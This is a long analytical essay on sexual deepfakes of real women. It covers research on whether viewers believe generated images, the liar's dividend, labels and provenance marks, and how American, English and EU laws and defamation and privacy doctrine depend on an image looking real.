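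Many of the people who shared the images had a motive to believe them, or at least to want others to. Ayyub's attackers were already angry about something she had never said. One of the accounts that shared the supposed pictures of the activist displayed support for the BJP. Hunter still wonders whether whoever targeted her hated her, hated women in power or objected to her being a Catholic nationalist. Her uncle had no such motive, but he may have believed the video was real just because he heard about it from a friend.

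Poor picture quality is the hardest feature to establish, because nobody has published measurements of the files people received. Hunter's clip may have hidden the face altogether, and compression had probably removed detail from the copies of Hunter's and Ayyub's videos that circulated on WhatsApp. Shah's video had flaws that a frame-by-frame check could find, but someone watching it once on a phone might well have missed them.

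Realism mattered in these cases, but mostly in a form that was available long before AI. Viewers saw real rooms and real bodies because a camera had recorded them, and a cartoon would not have worked. The deceiver also had to give viewers a reason to believe that the woman was the person claimed. A face swap does this, and a caption with two photographs may do nearly as well when the face is hard to see. Using existing footage also made the deception easier to expose. Hunter, the journalists who checked Shah's video and Alt News all exposed the false claim by finding the original, which would be impossible for a fully generated scene because none exists.

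These features may partly reflect which hoaxes become known. A case reaches the news when the woman learns of it and is willing to speak, or when a fact-checker can prove where the pictures came from. Politicians and journalists are therefore over-represented, as are fakes that an image search can trace. A fake that everyone in a group chat believed, but that the woman never heard about, would go unreported. Most fakes that carried the same claim of a leak but convinced nobody would also go unreported, so we can't tell from these cases how much such a claim raises the chance of belief.

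## What changes as generators improve

People who once needed real footage to deceive viewers can increasingly generate a whole scene. Some writers expect better generators to deceive more people. Others expect people to become so distrustful that sexual images, fake or genuine, can no longer expose anyone. A third possibility is that little will change where viewers can already tell from the setting that a scene is invented.

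### How real generated video looks now

In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026) showed 973 American adults 18 short, silent clips of everyday scenes. Half were recordings, and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. People were right 62.5% of the time (d′ = 0.66). Because they had almost no bias toward either answer, they must have mistaken more than a third of the generated clips for genuine ones, and about the same share of the genuine clips for AI. The researchers had screened the generated clips for realism, so unselected clips would probably have been easier to identify.

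On average, participants predicted their own scores almost exactly. But those who were overconfident in their answers were more willing to share the clips and more likely to call them human-made.

*Synthetic Realities* (2026) tested three ways of generating video on 87 viewers. Text-to-video works from a written description, image-to-video animates a still picture, and outpainting extends existing footage beyond the edges of the frame. Viewers called 36% of the genuine footage AI, so the last column of the table, calculated from the percentages, compares each method with that figure.

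| Method | Viewers called it AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video | 79% | 1.2 |
| Outpainting | 49% | 0.3 |
| Text-to-video | 43% | 0.2 |

In one study, viewers could hardly tell text-to-video clips from recordings. They did much better with clips animated from still pictures, which is mildly encouraging because someone making a sexual video of a real person may well start from a photograph of her. But the study had few viewers, and it used a different generator for each of its three methods, so the gap may come partly from the generators.

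Neither experiment included sexual material. Generators may still produce visible flaws more often when they show bodies in contact than when they show a cat or a glacier. But for some everyday scenes, flaws no longer help an attentive viewer much in recognizing synthetic media, and that has been nearly true of the best still images for a while.

### The forecast that more fakes will deceive

The argument for this forecast is that visible flaws used to show viewers that media was synthetic, and better generators remove those flaws. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, says that newer generators have resolved the flaws between frames that investigators once used as evidence of fakery. That claim is too strong, since in November 2026 researchers were still working on body parts that morph or melt in generated video, but such flaws are decreasing.

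Story and Jenkins, the philosophers who object to tampering with someone's social identity, give a reason to think realism matters beyond removing clues. They use the term "phenomenal immediacy" for how hard a representation is to doubt while one is looking at it. A convincing video has much more of it than a written story. They give the Holodeck in *Star Trek*, a room that surrounds its user with lifelike simulations, as an example of something with even more. In one episode, a crew member uses it to simulate his colleagues without asking them. Story and Jenkins think that circulating such a simulation would wrong the colleagues more seriously than circulating a deepfake.

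Their argument is moral, and turning it into a forecast requires a further step. A fake can be hard to doubt while it is on the screen and easy to reject a minute later. This is roughly what happened to the MP who knew that the Grok pictures of her were fake but found them viscerally real. Immediacy could therefore rise steadily while the number of people deceived hardly changes. In that case, the person shown would suffer more distress, and viewers might be left with stronger associations.

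Story and Jenkins also point to research showing that people keep believing things after the evidence for them has been discredited. They presume this holds for beliefs formed by watching something, though they found no study that tested it. If they are right, greater realism could affect how long people hold a false belief as well as how many people form it.

Flaws may have taken away little credibility in the first place. Wegmann and colleagues made synthetic versions of a video about viruses and asked viewers to rate the credibility of its message out of 7. The average was 6.18 for the untouched recording and 5.64 for the version with a synthetic face and voice. That is a modest drop for a fairly crude fake, although believing a lesson about measles differs from believing that a woman took part in a sexual scene.

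In an earlier experiment, the same team laid a ghostly duplicate image over a genuine recording, and its credibility rating fell from 6.2 to 5.8. Viewers found a real video less credible because it looked odd, so visible flaws were never a very reliable sign that a video was fake.

The forecast is most plausible where viewers have some reason to trust the source. In the earlier Bayesian example, perfect realism raised belief in a fake from 66% to 80% in a private chat but left it at 1% on a site for fakes. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes a fraud that fits this pattern. In January 2024, criminals used AI-generated participants in a video conference to trick the engineering firm Arup into authorising transfers of $25 million. The fake faces had to be good, but people also seldom doubt that the others in a work meeting are real. Viewers bring the same kind of trust to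 a sexual image that a friend forwards in a group chat.

### The forecast that sexual images will lose their power

The same improvement in generators leads Viola and Voto (2023), in *Designed to abuse?*, to a "qualified optimism" about intimate images shared without consent. They expect such images to lose much of their appeal to perpetrators as deepfakes spread, and therefore to circulate less.

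The argument is clearest in an earlier essay, Viola and Voto's *La diffusione non consensuale di contenuti intimi ai tempi dei deepfake* (2021), which begins with two philosophical attitudes to testimony. Thomas Reid thought we may trust what others tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it, whereas David Hume wanted an independent reason before trusting it. Most people treat photographs in Reid's way because they assume that a photograph comes from a camera pointed at something. As that assumption becomes obsolete, people should start treating realistic images in Hume's way.

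Viola and Voto suggest that stolen intimate pictures attract people less because of how they look than because they make viewers feel close to a real person. They cite a study in which about a fifth of such pictures came with personal details such as the victim's name or age. They also borrow a thought experiment from Walton about Chuck Close, who painted portraits that look like photographs. When we learn that such a portrait is a painting, we feel less in contact with the man in it, and if it were a nude we might feel less embarrassed. Viola and Voto expect people to become similarly disenchanted with intimate images in general once nobody can assume that a camera was involved.

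Viola and Voto discuss an email that one of them received from a supposed hacker, who claimed to have filmed the recipient through a webcam while they watched pornography and demanded $2,000 in bitcoin. They think that if everybody knew such footage was easy to fake, the recipient could ignore the threat. Even if the hacker had a genuine video and released it, the victim could say it was a forgery.

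They still want laws against sharing such images, because the change in habits would be slow (they imagine it thirty years on) and people whose images are circulating now can't wait for it. In *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, Crippen similarly predicts that if people stop assuming photograph-like images are true, some of the harm of deepfakes should fade, though some deepfakes would still be objectionable as infringements of privacy.

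One could make the bolder argument, without those qualifications, that ubiquity alone ends the privacy harm. If anyone can produce a nude picture of anyone, you learn nothing about the person in it by seeing it.

This argument is correct about information, at least for a stranger who has only the picture to go on. But a former partner who took a genuine photograph knows it is genuine, and so does the woman in it. Other people's doubt may not make her feel much less exposed. The argument also doesn't address harms that don't depend on belief, such as seeing that a stranger wants to humiliate her. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) note in *There is nothing fake about the harm* that reports of sexual deepfake abuse are increasing around the world as the tools become easier to get. Wider availability has not reduced the abuse so far, though this doesn't refute a forecast about the long run.

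Doubt might not reduce demand much either, since Marini and colleagues found only slightly lower arousal for pictures that people thought were AI-made. Viola and Voto exclude openly labelled fakes because they are concerned with images presented as real, but the audience for labelled fakes suggests that many people don't need the images to be presented that way.

In the email example, a woman who receives a threat can dismiss it only if she is confident that her parents, her employer and her friends will all be sceptical. Widespread doubt is not enough, because if one of them still thinks video is hard to fake, she has some reason to fear the threat.

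There is little evidence of this kind of general distrust. Participants in Xue's study, who knew that some of the clips were generated, showed no overall bias towards judging clips real or generated. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, participants judging photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence rejected 35.8% of the genuine ones, and 51.3% of the genuine receipts and lists. Those figures are high, but the researchers had told participants to expect fakes, and they wrongly accepted about as many photographs as they wrongly rejected.

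A case from Sudan suggests that doubt may spread selectively. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording in which the head of Sudan's army, General al-Burhan, appeared to order his soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. The fact-checkers Beam Mersad found that AI had generated the audio. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the replies. Most commenters distrusted the recording, mainly because the story clashed with their politics. Only 10.3% of comments mentioned the use of AI. Some of those who believed the recording interpreted it to fit their existing views.

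If doubt about sexual images works like this, it will protect people whom viewers already like. A popular woman's friends will assume that a video of her is fake, while people who already resent her, or who think badly of women in general, will go on believing it. That would be close to the opposite of what Viola and Voto hope for, because the people most likely to use an image against someone would be the least likely to doubt it.

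### When people dismiss genuine recordings

If people came to distrust video in general, Viola and Voto's blackmail victim could escape embarrassment by calling a genuine video a forgery, and someone filmed committing rape could make the same claim. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this the liar's dividend, the benefit people get from the existence of fakes when they dismiss true recordings.

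*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on the International Criminal Court, describes how this might work in war crimes cases. A state confronted with footage of soldiers mistreating detainees could claim the images are fabricated. The claim can be useful even if the judges reject it, presumably because the other side has to spend time and money answering it.

According to *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), the liar's dividend extends older defences in which the accused blames malicious software or someone else. Forensic examiners have developed ways to test those defences in cases about child sexual abuse material. Much less work exists on testing the claim that a recording is fake, which is hardest to rebut when nobody can show where the file has been.

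Experiments so far conflict on whether people benefit from dismissing real evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real scandal in which a former politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents.

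Appealing to uncertainty and blaming opponents both worked against a written report. In the first experiment, they cut the share of people who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. When participants had watched a video of the incident, appealing to uncertainty had no effect. Blaming opponents also failed against video in February 2021, but it raised support a little in November 2022. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. Growing awareness may explain the change, though the second test also came just after an election, when people may have been more partisan.

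Grohmann, Halle and Appel found a much larger effect with video in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026). In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine seeing it with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake.

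| Average rating out of 7 | After an apology | After a false deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Video seems manipulated, first politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Video seems manipulated, second politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The choice of comparison probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The German study compared the lie with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk and so may make any other response look better. Schiff and colleagues' video experiments compared the lie with saying nothing. In the German study, only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings came from people believing that the video had been manipulated, which also suggests that the apology itself lowered ratings. Still, a single sentence from an unknown politician made people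 noticeably more suspicious of a genuine recording, and nobody in the earlier video experiments had seen the output of generators as good as today's.

None of these experiments concerned sexual material. Schiff and colleagues mention sex videos of disputed authenticity that allegedly show politicians in Malaysia and Brazil, but did not test anything similar. It is hard to guess how the results would differ for sexual material. People might find a denial easier to accept because they already associate deepfakes with pornography, but they might also hold a sexual scandal against a woman whatever she says about it.

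Participants in these studies couldn't check whether the politician was lying, so a true denial would have sounded the same as a false one. Where false denials failed against video, true ones would probably have failed too, and Schiff and colleagues suspect that there may be no "truth-teller's dividend" either. A woman may therefore struggle to convince people that a realistic deepfake isn't her. If denials become more persuasive as awareness of deepfakes grows, that will help her, but it will also help a man whose victim has a genuine recording of what he did.

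Someone whose real intimate pictures have leaked may want her neighbours to think they are fake, but she needs the police and the platform to accept that they are genuine, or at least to act without deciding whether they are. General distrust of such pictures would help her with the neighbours, but she could lose the sympathy of people who assume that a fake is nothing to be upset about.

### The forecast that little will change where the setting is clear

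The third, narrower forecast is that if people judge a video partly by its source, as Harris thinks, viewers on a deepfake site should keep disbelieving its videos however real they look. The Sudanese replies somewhat support this, since hardly anyone who replied judged the recording by its technical quality.

The evidence for this forecast is better than for the other two, but it covers the cases in which deception was never the main concern. This forecast and the first could both be right, since belief could rise in private chats while staying near zero on labelled sites. A survey that averaged the two settings would then give a figure that was accurate for neither.

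The weakness of relying on context is that images get shared outside the places where viewers know they are synthetic, so the practical question is whether labels or marks can stay attached to the images.

### Whether labels and watermarks can replace flaws

Platforms can put labels next to images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online, either with or without a label underneath. Some labels described the image as AI-generated, and others described it as altered, false or potentially misleading.

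All of the labels lowered belief in what the post claimed, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. At 0.25, the typical person who saw a label believed the post about as much as someone at the 40th percentile of those who saw none. A label saying both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead had the largest effect, 0.34 standard deviations.

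The plain "AI-generated" label made people believe the post less, but it made almost no difference to whether they said they would share it. The effect on sharing was 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, both too small to distinguish from zero.

For most AI images, it may be harmless if labels inform people without changing what they do, and Wittenberg and colleagues note that a platform might want this. With a sexual deepfake, a label could protect the woman's reputation a little while doing nothing to slow the image's spread. This is an extrapolation, since none of the evidence comes from sexual images, and people's stated intentions may not match their behaviour. The labels were also easy to miss, and some participants said they didn't notice theirs at first, even with only one post to look at.

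Partial labelling may also lead viewers who are used to seeing labels on fakes to assume that an unlabelled image is genuine. Wittenberg and colleagues raise this possibility and say that earlier research has produced mixed results. The effect would matter a great deal for sexual deepfakes, because they are most likely to deceive in private messages, where a platform's labels are least likely to appear.

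The alternatives to a platform's notice go into the file itself, and they fail in different ways.

| Kind of mark | How it works | What a screenshot does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | Words or a logo in the picture | Copies it, unless someone crops it out |
| Invisible watermark | A pattern in the pixels that software can detect | May preserve or damage it, depending on the method |
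| Provenance record | Signed information attached to the file about how it was made and edited | Leaves it behind, because the screenshot is a new file |

Visible marks are the easiest to understand and to remove. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) cropped the marks off clips from Veo 3.1 before showing them to viewers. A study of photographs of damaged goods did the same with one generator by cutting off the bottom 8% of each picture. Anyone else could do this as easily. Makers can also charge for output without a mark. Viola and Voto write that the "fake" watermark on the 2019 nudifying application disappeared in the paid version, though Ajder and colleagues reported that a smaller one remained.

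*Can You Trust What You See?* recommends provenance records, particularly the industry standard C2PA Content Credentials, together with trained human reviewers and AI screening. That makes sense for an insurer who can insist on the original file, but a person who gets a picture in a group chat usually can't. As of 2026, there is still little documentation of how often provenance records survive the route a sexual deepfake typically takes, through several apps and perhaps a photograph of somebody's screen. The records may also never be attached, because people who run nudifying services have little reason to mark their output.

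A missing provenance record is almost no help in judging whether an image is genuine, because most genuine photographs lack one too and will for years. Provenance may be more useful for defending genuine footage. If a phone signs its recordings, someone who filmed real abuse can use the signature to answer a claim that the footage is fake, provided she kept the original. But if courts and police came to expect such a signature, people with older phones would be easier to dismiss.

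Wegmann and colleagues advise teaching people that the absence of visible flaws is not evidence that a video is authentic. The same advice will apply to missing marks. It is harder to follow than it sounds, because viewers have to look at something that seems entirely real and conclude nothing from that.

### What would separate the forecasts

As generators improve, researchers could test all three by repeatedly measuring what people believe about genuine and generated pictures of consenting or invented adults in different settings.

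| Observation over time | More fakes deceive | Distrust becomes general | Setting decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in unlabelled fakes from a friend | Rises | Falls | Could go either way |
| Belief in genuine images from a friend | Stays about the same | Falls | Could go either way |
| Belief in fakes on a site for fakes | Rises, if flaws were what viewers relied on | Stays low | Stays low |

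The second row matters most, and studies of deepfakes often leave it out. We can't tell whether falling belief in fakes is good news without knowing whether belief in genuine images has fallen too. In signal detection terms, viewers under the first forecast lose sensitivity while their bias stays the same, and under the second they become increasingly biased towards "fake". Laboratory tests in which participants are told to expect a mixture of real and generated images can measure the loss of sensitivity, but they measure bias poorly because telling people this makes them suspicious.

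Viola and Voto's forecast also implies that people will share fewer genuine intimate images without consent and that fewer targets of sexual blackmail will pay. Police and helplines count reports of both kinds of abuse, but the counts also change with new laws and with victims' willingness to come forward. A fall in reports would be weak evidence for the forecast unless surveys of the general population also showed a decline.

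Research on the liar's dividend lacks an experiment about a sexual allegation. An actor could consent to appear in a mild recording and in a generated copy of it. Participants would see one or the other, followed by either a denial or no response. Comparing the four groups would show how much a denial helps someone who is lying, how much it helps someone who is telling the truth, and whether viewers can tell the two apart.

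## Laws that turn on whether an image looks real

A sexual picture can be recognisable as a particular woman without looking like a photograph of her. Several lawmakers have excluded such pictures by limiting their rules to images that look real. A better generator can therefore produce an image that these rules cover, even if nobody believes the image is genuine.

### "Indistinguishable" in American law

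The U.S. Congress, in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), made it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. This means an intimate image, made or altered with technology, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also show that:

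- she did not consent to publication
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- it is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended to harm her or did harm her, which includes psychological harm

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three for an image of a minor, where the rules on intent differ.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone believed the image. The test is whether it would look genuine to a reasonable person, but Congress did not specify how carefully that person looks. In the portrait experiment described earlier, people recognised about 85% of the generated pictures, so a defendant could argue that images like those are distinguishable from real ones. A prosecutor could answer that the reasonable person is someone who comes across the picture and seldom searches for flaws. If courts accept the defendant's argument,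 whether publishing an image was a crime could depend on flaws that few people notice, such as waxy skin.

It is also unclear whether a label makes a difference. A watermark across the picture is arguably part of the image "as a whole", while a caption beneath it arguably is not. The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025) addresses this question. The bill would let victims sue people who make, share or solicit such images. It also uses the word "indistinguishable", but would cover an image "regardless of whether a label" or the setting indicates that it is fake. Victims could claim $150,000 in fixed damages, or $250,000 if the conduct was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but it had stalled in the House of Representatives by 17 November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

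The bill is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2025, because it came later and from only one chamber. A defendant could still argue that it shows Congress knows how to rule out labels as a defence and chose not to then, but the senators may only have wanted to remove any doubt.

The first cases under the Take It Down Act have not settled the question. The first person convicted pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, so no jury had to apply the definition. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that he received a 15-year sentence in September 2026, which also covered cyberstalking and obscene images of children.

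In June 2026 federal authorities seized a website that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey (*United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). The site's address contained the word "fake", but a judge still found probable cause to believe that people were using the site to break the law. That is mildly encouraging for victims of labelled deepfakes, but probable cause is a much lower standard than a conviction requires, and the finding was not a ruling on labels.

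Congress also required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This requirement uses the broader term "intimate visual depiction", without the word "indistinguishable", so a woman might be able to have a crude fake removed even if publishing it was not a crime. But it isn't certain that the broader term covers fakes at all. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, says this question is unsettled under a 2022 law that lets people sue over genuine intimate images. It also notes that the Take It Down Act does not expressly let victims sue.

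### What an image "appears to be" in English law

The wording in England and Wales is looser. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (*Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult*) makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of someone who does not consent, unless the maker reasonably believes they consent. The image must appear "to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person". Prosecutors don't have to show that the maker shared it or meant any harm.

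Parliament passed this offence in the summer of 2025, but the government brought it into force only in early February 2026, after the controversy over Grok, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). Sharing such images without consent was already a crime. For that offence, the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* (2003) defines a photograph or film to include any image, however made, "which appears to be a photograph or film".

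An image can appear to be a photograph even if it is distinguishable from a genuine one. A nudified picture of a woman with a blurred join at the neck may look like a badly edited photograph, which is probably enough for the offence in England. The words "or to include" might also cover a crude collage with her real face pasted on. A drawing of her would fall outside the offence, however recognisable she was.

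Parliament has since applied the same idea to software. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, contains an offence of making or supplying *purported intimate image generators*. As with the creation offence, Royal Assent may not have brought this offence into force immediately.

Realism matters less when the person shown is a child. In *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, the legal scholar Keren-Paz (2025) explains that English law covers photographs of child sexual abuse, "pseudo photographs" that look like them, and non-photographic images such as drawings. In the United States, a federal appeals panel decided in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated abuse images at home if they show no real child. Cole reports that prosecutors had described the images as "hyper-realistic". The defendant still faces charges of producing and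 distributing them.

### The European Union's duty to disclose

In its AI Act of 2024, the European Union defined a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". People who use AI to make a deep fake must disclose that it is artificial. If the deep fake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", they may disclose this in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. The Act set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026.

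The duty is meant to prevent deception, so a maker can satisfy it by clearly labelling a sexual deepfake, even if the woman did not consent. Any criminal penalty has to come from other laws. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from the duty, and they include many who make these images.

A maker might claim the lighter duty by citing the philosophical view that pornography is fiction. But the work must be "evidently" fictional, and a realistic face swap may not look like fiction to someone who receives a copy.

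### The reasonable viewer in defamation law

Someone who sues for defamation in the United States has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about her that harmed her reputation. Courts ask whether a reasonable viewer would take the work as stating actual facts. If not, the First Amendment generally protects it as parody, fiction or exaggeration.

The best-known case concerns a spoof drinks advertisement in *Hustler* magazine in which the preacher Jerry Falwell supposedly described an absurd first sexual experience. It carried a small disclaimer that it was not to be taken seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's defamation claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the advertisement as factual, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned that award in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988).

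In *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), a former Miss Wyoming sued over a magazine story in which a beauty queen from that state had magical sexual powers that made a man levitate. As George recounts, a jury awarded her $26 million, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because readers would have understood the relevant passages as "pure fantasy and nothing else".

Readers could recognise both works as invented from their content. A realistic sexual deepfake seldom contains anything impossible, so a defendant would have to rely on a label or on where the image appeared. Such context protected the newspaper in an English case, *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995). The newspaper had printed pictures from a pornographic computer game whose makers had put two soap actors' faces on other people's bodies, in an article that explained the pictures were fake and criticised the game. The actors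 accepted that the article as a whole did not defame them, but argued that some readers would look only at the pictures and headlines. Keren-Paz notes that the court refused to consider those readers separately.

### Whether a known fake can still state a fact

George argues that a photorealistic sexual deepfake can make a false statement of fact even when viewers know it is synthetic. On this view, "fake" describes only how the image was made, and the image still conveys a claim about how the woman's body looks and how she behaves during sex. People can learn that software produced a picture and still think it shows roughly what she is like.

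A work that everyone knows is made up can still contain a false claim, as the earlier discussion of historical novels suggests. George notes that the makers of the 2019 nudifying application advertised it as revealing the truth beneath clothing. A customer who believed that might have taken the result as a good estimate of a woman's body. George also cites research in which most viewers of ordinary pornography considered the performers and the sex real, although they knew the performers were acting. But those viewers were right that real people had been filmed. A viewer who knows that a computer invented a body has much less reason to draw conclusions from it.

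George also relies on cases about crude or obviously mistaken images. In *Burton v. Crowell* (1936), a trick of perspective made a rider in a cigarette advertisement appear indecently exposed. The court let him sue because the picture subjected him to ridicule, even though everyone could see that the effect was accidental. In *Tharpe v. Lawidjaja* (2014), a court found crudely doctored sexual photographs of a youth soccer coach defamatory.

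These cases are less helpful than they seem. *Burton* was decided half a century before *Hustler v. Falwell*, and after *Hustler* a public figure would struggle to win on ridicule alone. The photographs in *Tharpe* came with text that called the coach a porn star and mentioned his employer, so the words may have mattered more than the pictures. The usual reasonable-viewer test still seems to favour the defendant when a deepfake is clearly labelled. George's argument is stronger when the label is vague or the maker presents the image as an accurate guess.

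If a court did accept that a deepfake stated a fact, the rest of the claim might be easier to prove. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Someone who used software to invent a scene knows it never happened, though people who merely share the video may not. George points out that the creator can't escape liability by saying the video was meant as a compliment.

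### Keren-Paz's privacy approach

Keren-Paz thinks victims should also be able to sue for breach of privacy, even though the image is false. Keren-Paz compares information to a gene, which can have several variants, arguing that if the appearance of someone's naked body is private, so is every claim about it, whether accurate or not. English courts already largely accept that false information can be private.

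A privacy claim has practical advantages over a defamation claim. A woman suing for defamation may have to argue in court about whether the image is accurate, which is the discussion she wanted to prevent. The court also has to decide whether the image would lower her reputation among right-thinking people, and finding that it would can seem to endorse the idea that sex disgraces a woman. A privacy claim avoids both problems. In England, it also gives her more time to sue and a better chance of an early injunction.

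In Keren-Paz's view, the distributor should be liable in the core case, where the image appears real and shows an identifiable person. The distributor should also be liable if the maker intended to show an invented woman but people reasonably believe the picture shows a real woman who looks like her.

Keren-Paz extends this more tentatively to "known fakes", which include drawings, poor-quality fakes and convincing images with a disclaimer. The argument depends partly on evidence that a claim can change people's opinions even when they know it is untrue. In one experiment, reading that someone had *not* slapped her brother damaged her reputation about as much as reading that she had. In another, people judged a person more harshly after satire than after direct criticism. This fits the experiments in which warnings removed only part of a deepfake's influence. Surveys in which the public condemned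 labelled sexual deepfakes also support some form of liability.

The comparison with genes is less convincing for a drawing that everyone knows is invented because, unlike an unlabelled fake, it doesn't appear to reveal anything private. Keren-Paz answers that the private subject is still being discussed without the person's permission, but admits to being uncertain. The argument then depends mostly on the harm and the lack of consent, and much less on whether the image conveys any information.

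Parody is the hardest case. Keren-Paz discusses a 2015 leaflet for a rock concert in Israel that showed a right-wing politician half undressed, with an armband resembling a swastika. He considers the armband a vile but fair comment on her politics, but the undressing had nothing to do with her views. People use that kind of attack mainly against women. If she had publicly condemned other people's sex lives, a sexual cartoon of her would have been easier to defend. So parody is not automatically exempt, and a court would have to weigh her privacy against the public interest in that joke.

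That would give judges considerable power over satire. In a 2007 case that Keren-Paz cites, the European Court of Human Rights found that Austrian courts had violated freedom of expression by ruling for a politician shown in a sexual scene in an artwork. The decision suggests that a recognisable face and sexual content are not always enough for liability.

Keren-Paz would not hold someone liable for making a sexual deepfake purely for private use, because he sees it as close to a fantasy. But if the image leaked, even by accident, the maker would have to compensate the woman, much as a landowner is liable when a reservoir floods the neighbours. The English creation offence, which Parliament had already passed when he published this, is stricter about realistic images, since it can apply even if the maker never shows them to anyone.

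### Three images compared

Suppose someone in each of these legal systems makes three sexual pictures of a private adult without her consent, posts them on a general public forum, and causes her serious distress. The first is a crude drawing with a recognisable face. The second is photorealistic, with a clear caption saying it is fake. The third is the same file without the caption. The table applies each test to the three pictures. Several of the answers are predictions because courts have not yet ruled on similar facts.

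| Test | Crude drawing | Photorealistic, labelled fake | Same image, no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, crime of publishing | No | Probably covered | Covered |
| DEFIANCE bill, not yet law | No | Covered | Covered |
| English creation and sharing offences | No | Very probably covered | Covered |
| EU disclosure duty, if the maker acts professionally | No duty | Duty met | Duty breached |
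| US defamation, usual reasonable-viewer test | Probably not | Probably not | Probably covered |
| US defamation, as George interprets it | Possibly, as ridicule | Covered | Covered |
| Privacy, as Keren-Paz proposes | Covered, provisionally | Covered, provisionally | Covered |
| A rule based only on consent | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The second and third pictures look identical, so the American and English offences should apply equally to both unless a court counts the caption as part of the image. Under the usual defamation test, the caption can decide the case because it changes what viewers take the picture to mean. The setting can also decide it, since a reasonable viewer might not take the unlabelled picture as a statement of fact if it appeared on a site that everyone knew was for deepfakes.

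As generators improve, fewer new images will resemble the first picture and more will resemble the other two. The Take It Down Act, the English offences and the EU duty will then cover a larger share of the images people make, without any change in their wording. The effect could be considerable where a law uses the word "indistinguishable", because a defendant will have fewer flaws to point to.

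Greater realism could make it easier or harder for victims to sue for defamation. If realistic fakes deceive more people, more unlabelled images will seem to be statements of fact. But if people become so used to fakes that they distrust every sexual image, a defendant could argue that no reasonable viewer would take one as factual. General distrust shouldn't weaken the American and English criminal tests in this way, because an image can look exactly like a photograph even to someone who doubts that it is one.

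A rule based only on consent would cover all three pictures, however good the generator was. Benn's argument for requiring consent, which doesn't depend on realism, supports such a rule. But without exceptions, the rule would also cover sexual cartoons of politicians, which is one reason for lawmakers to also require realism. A legislature could instead drop the realism requirement and protect satire directly, for example by exempting images on matters of public concern, as Congress does in the Take It Down Act. Courts would then have to decide whether a sexual picture contributed to public debate, as Keren-Paz tried to do with the concert leaflet, instead of whether it looked like a photograph.
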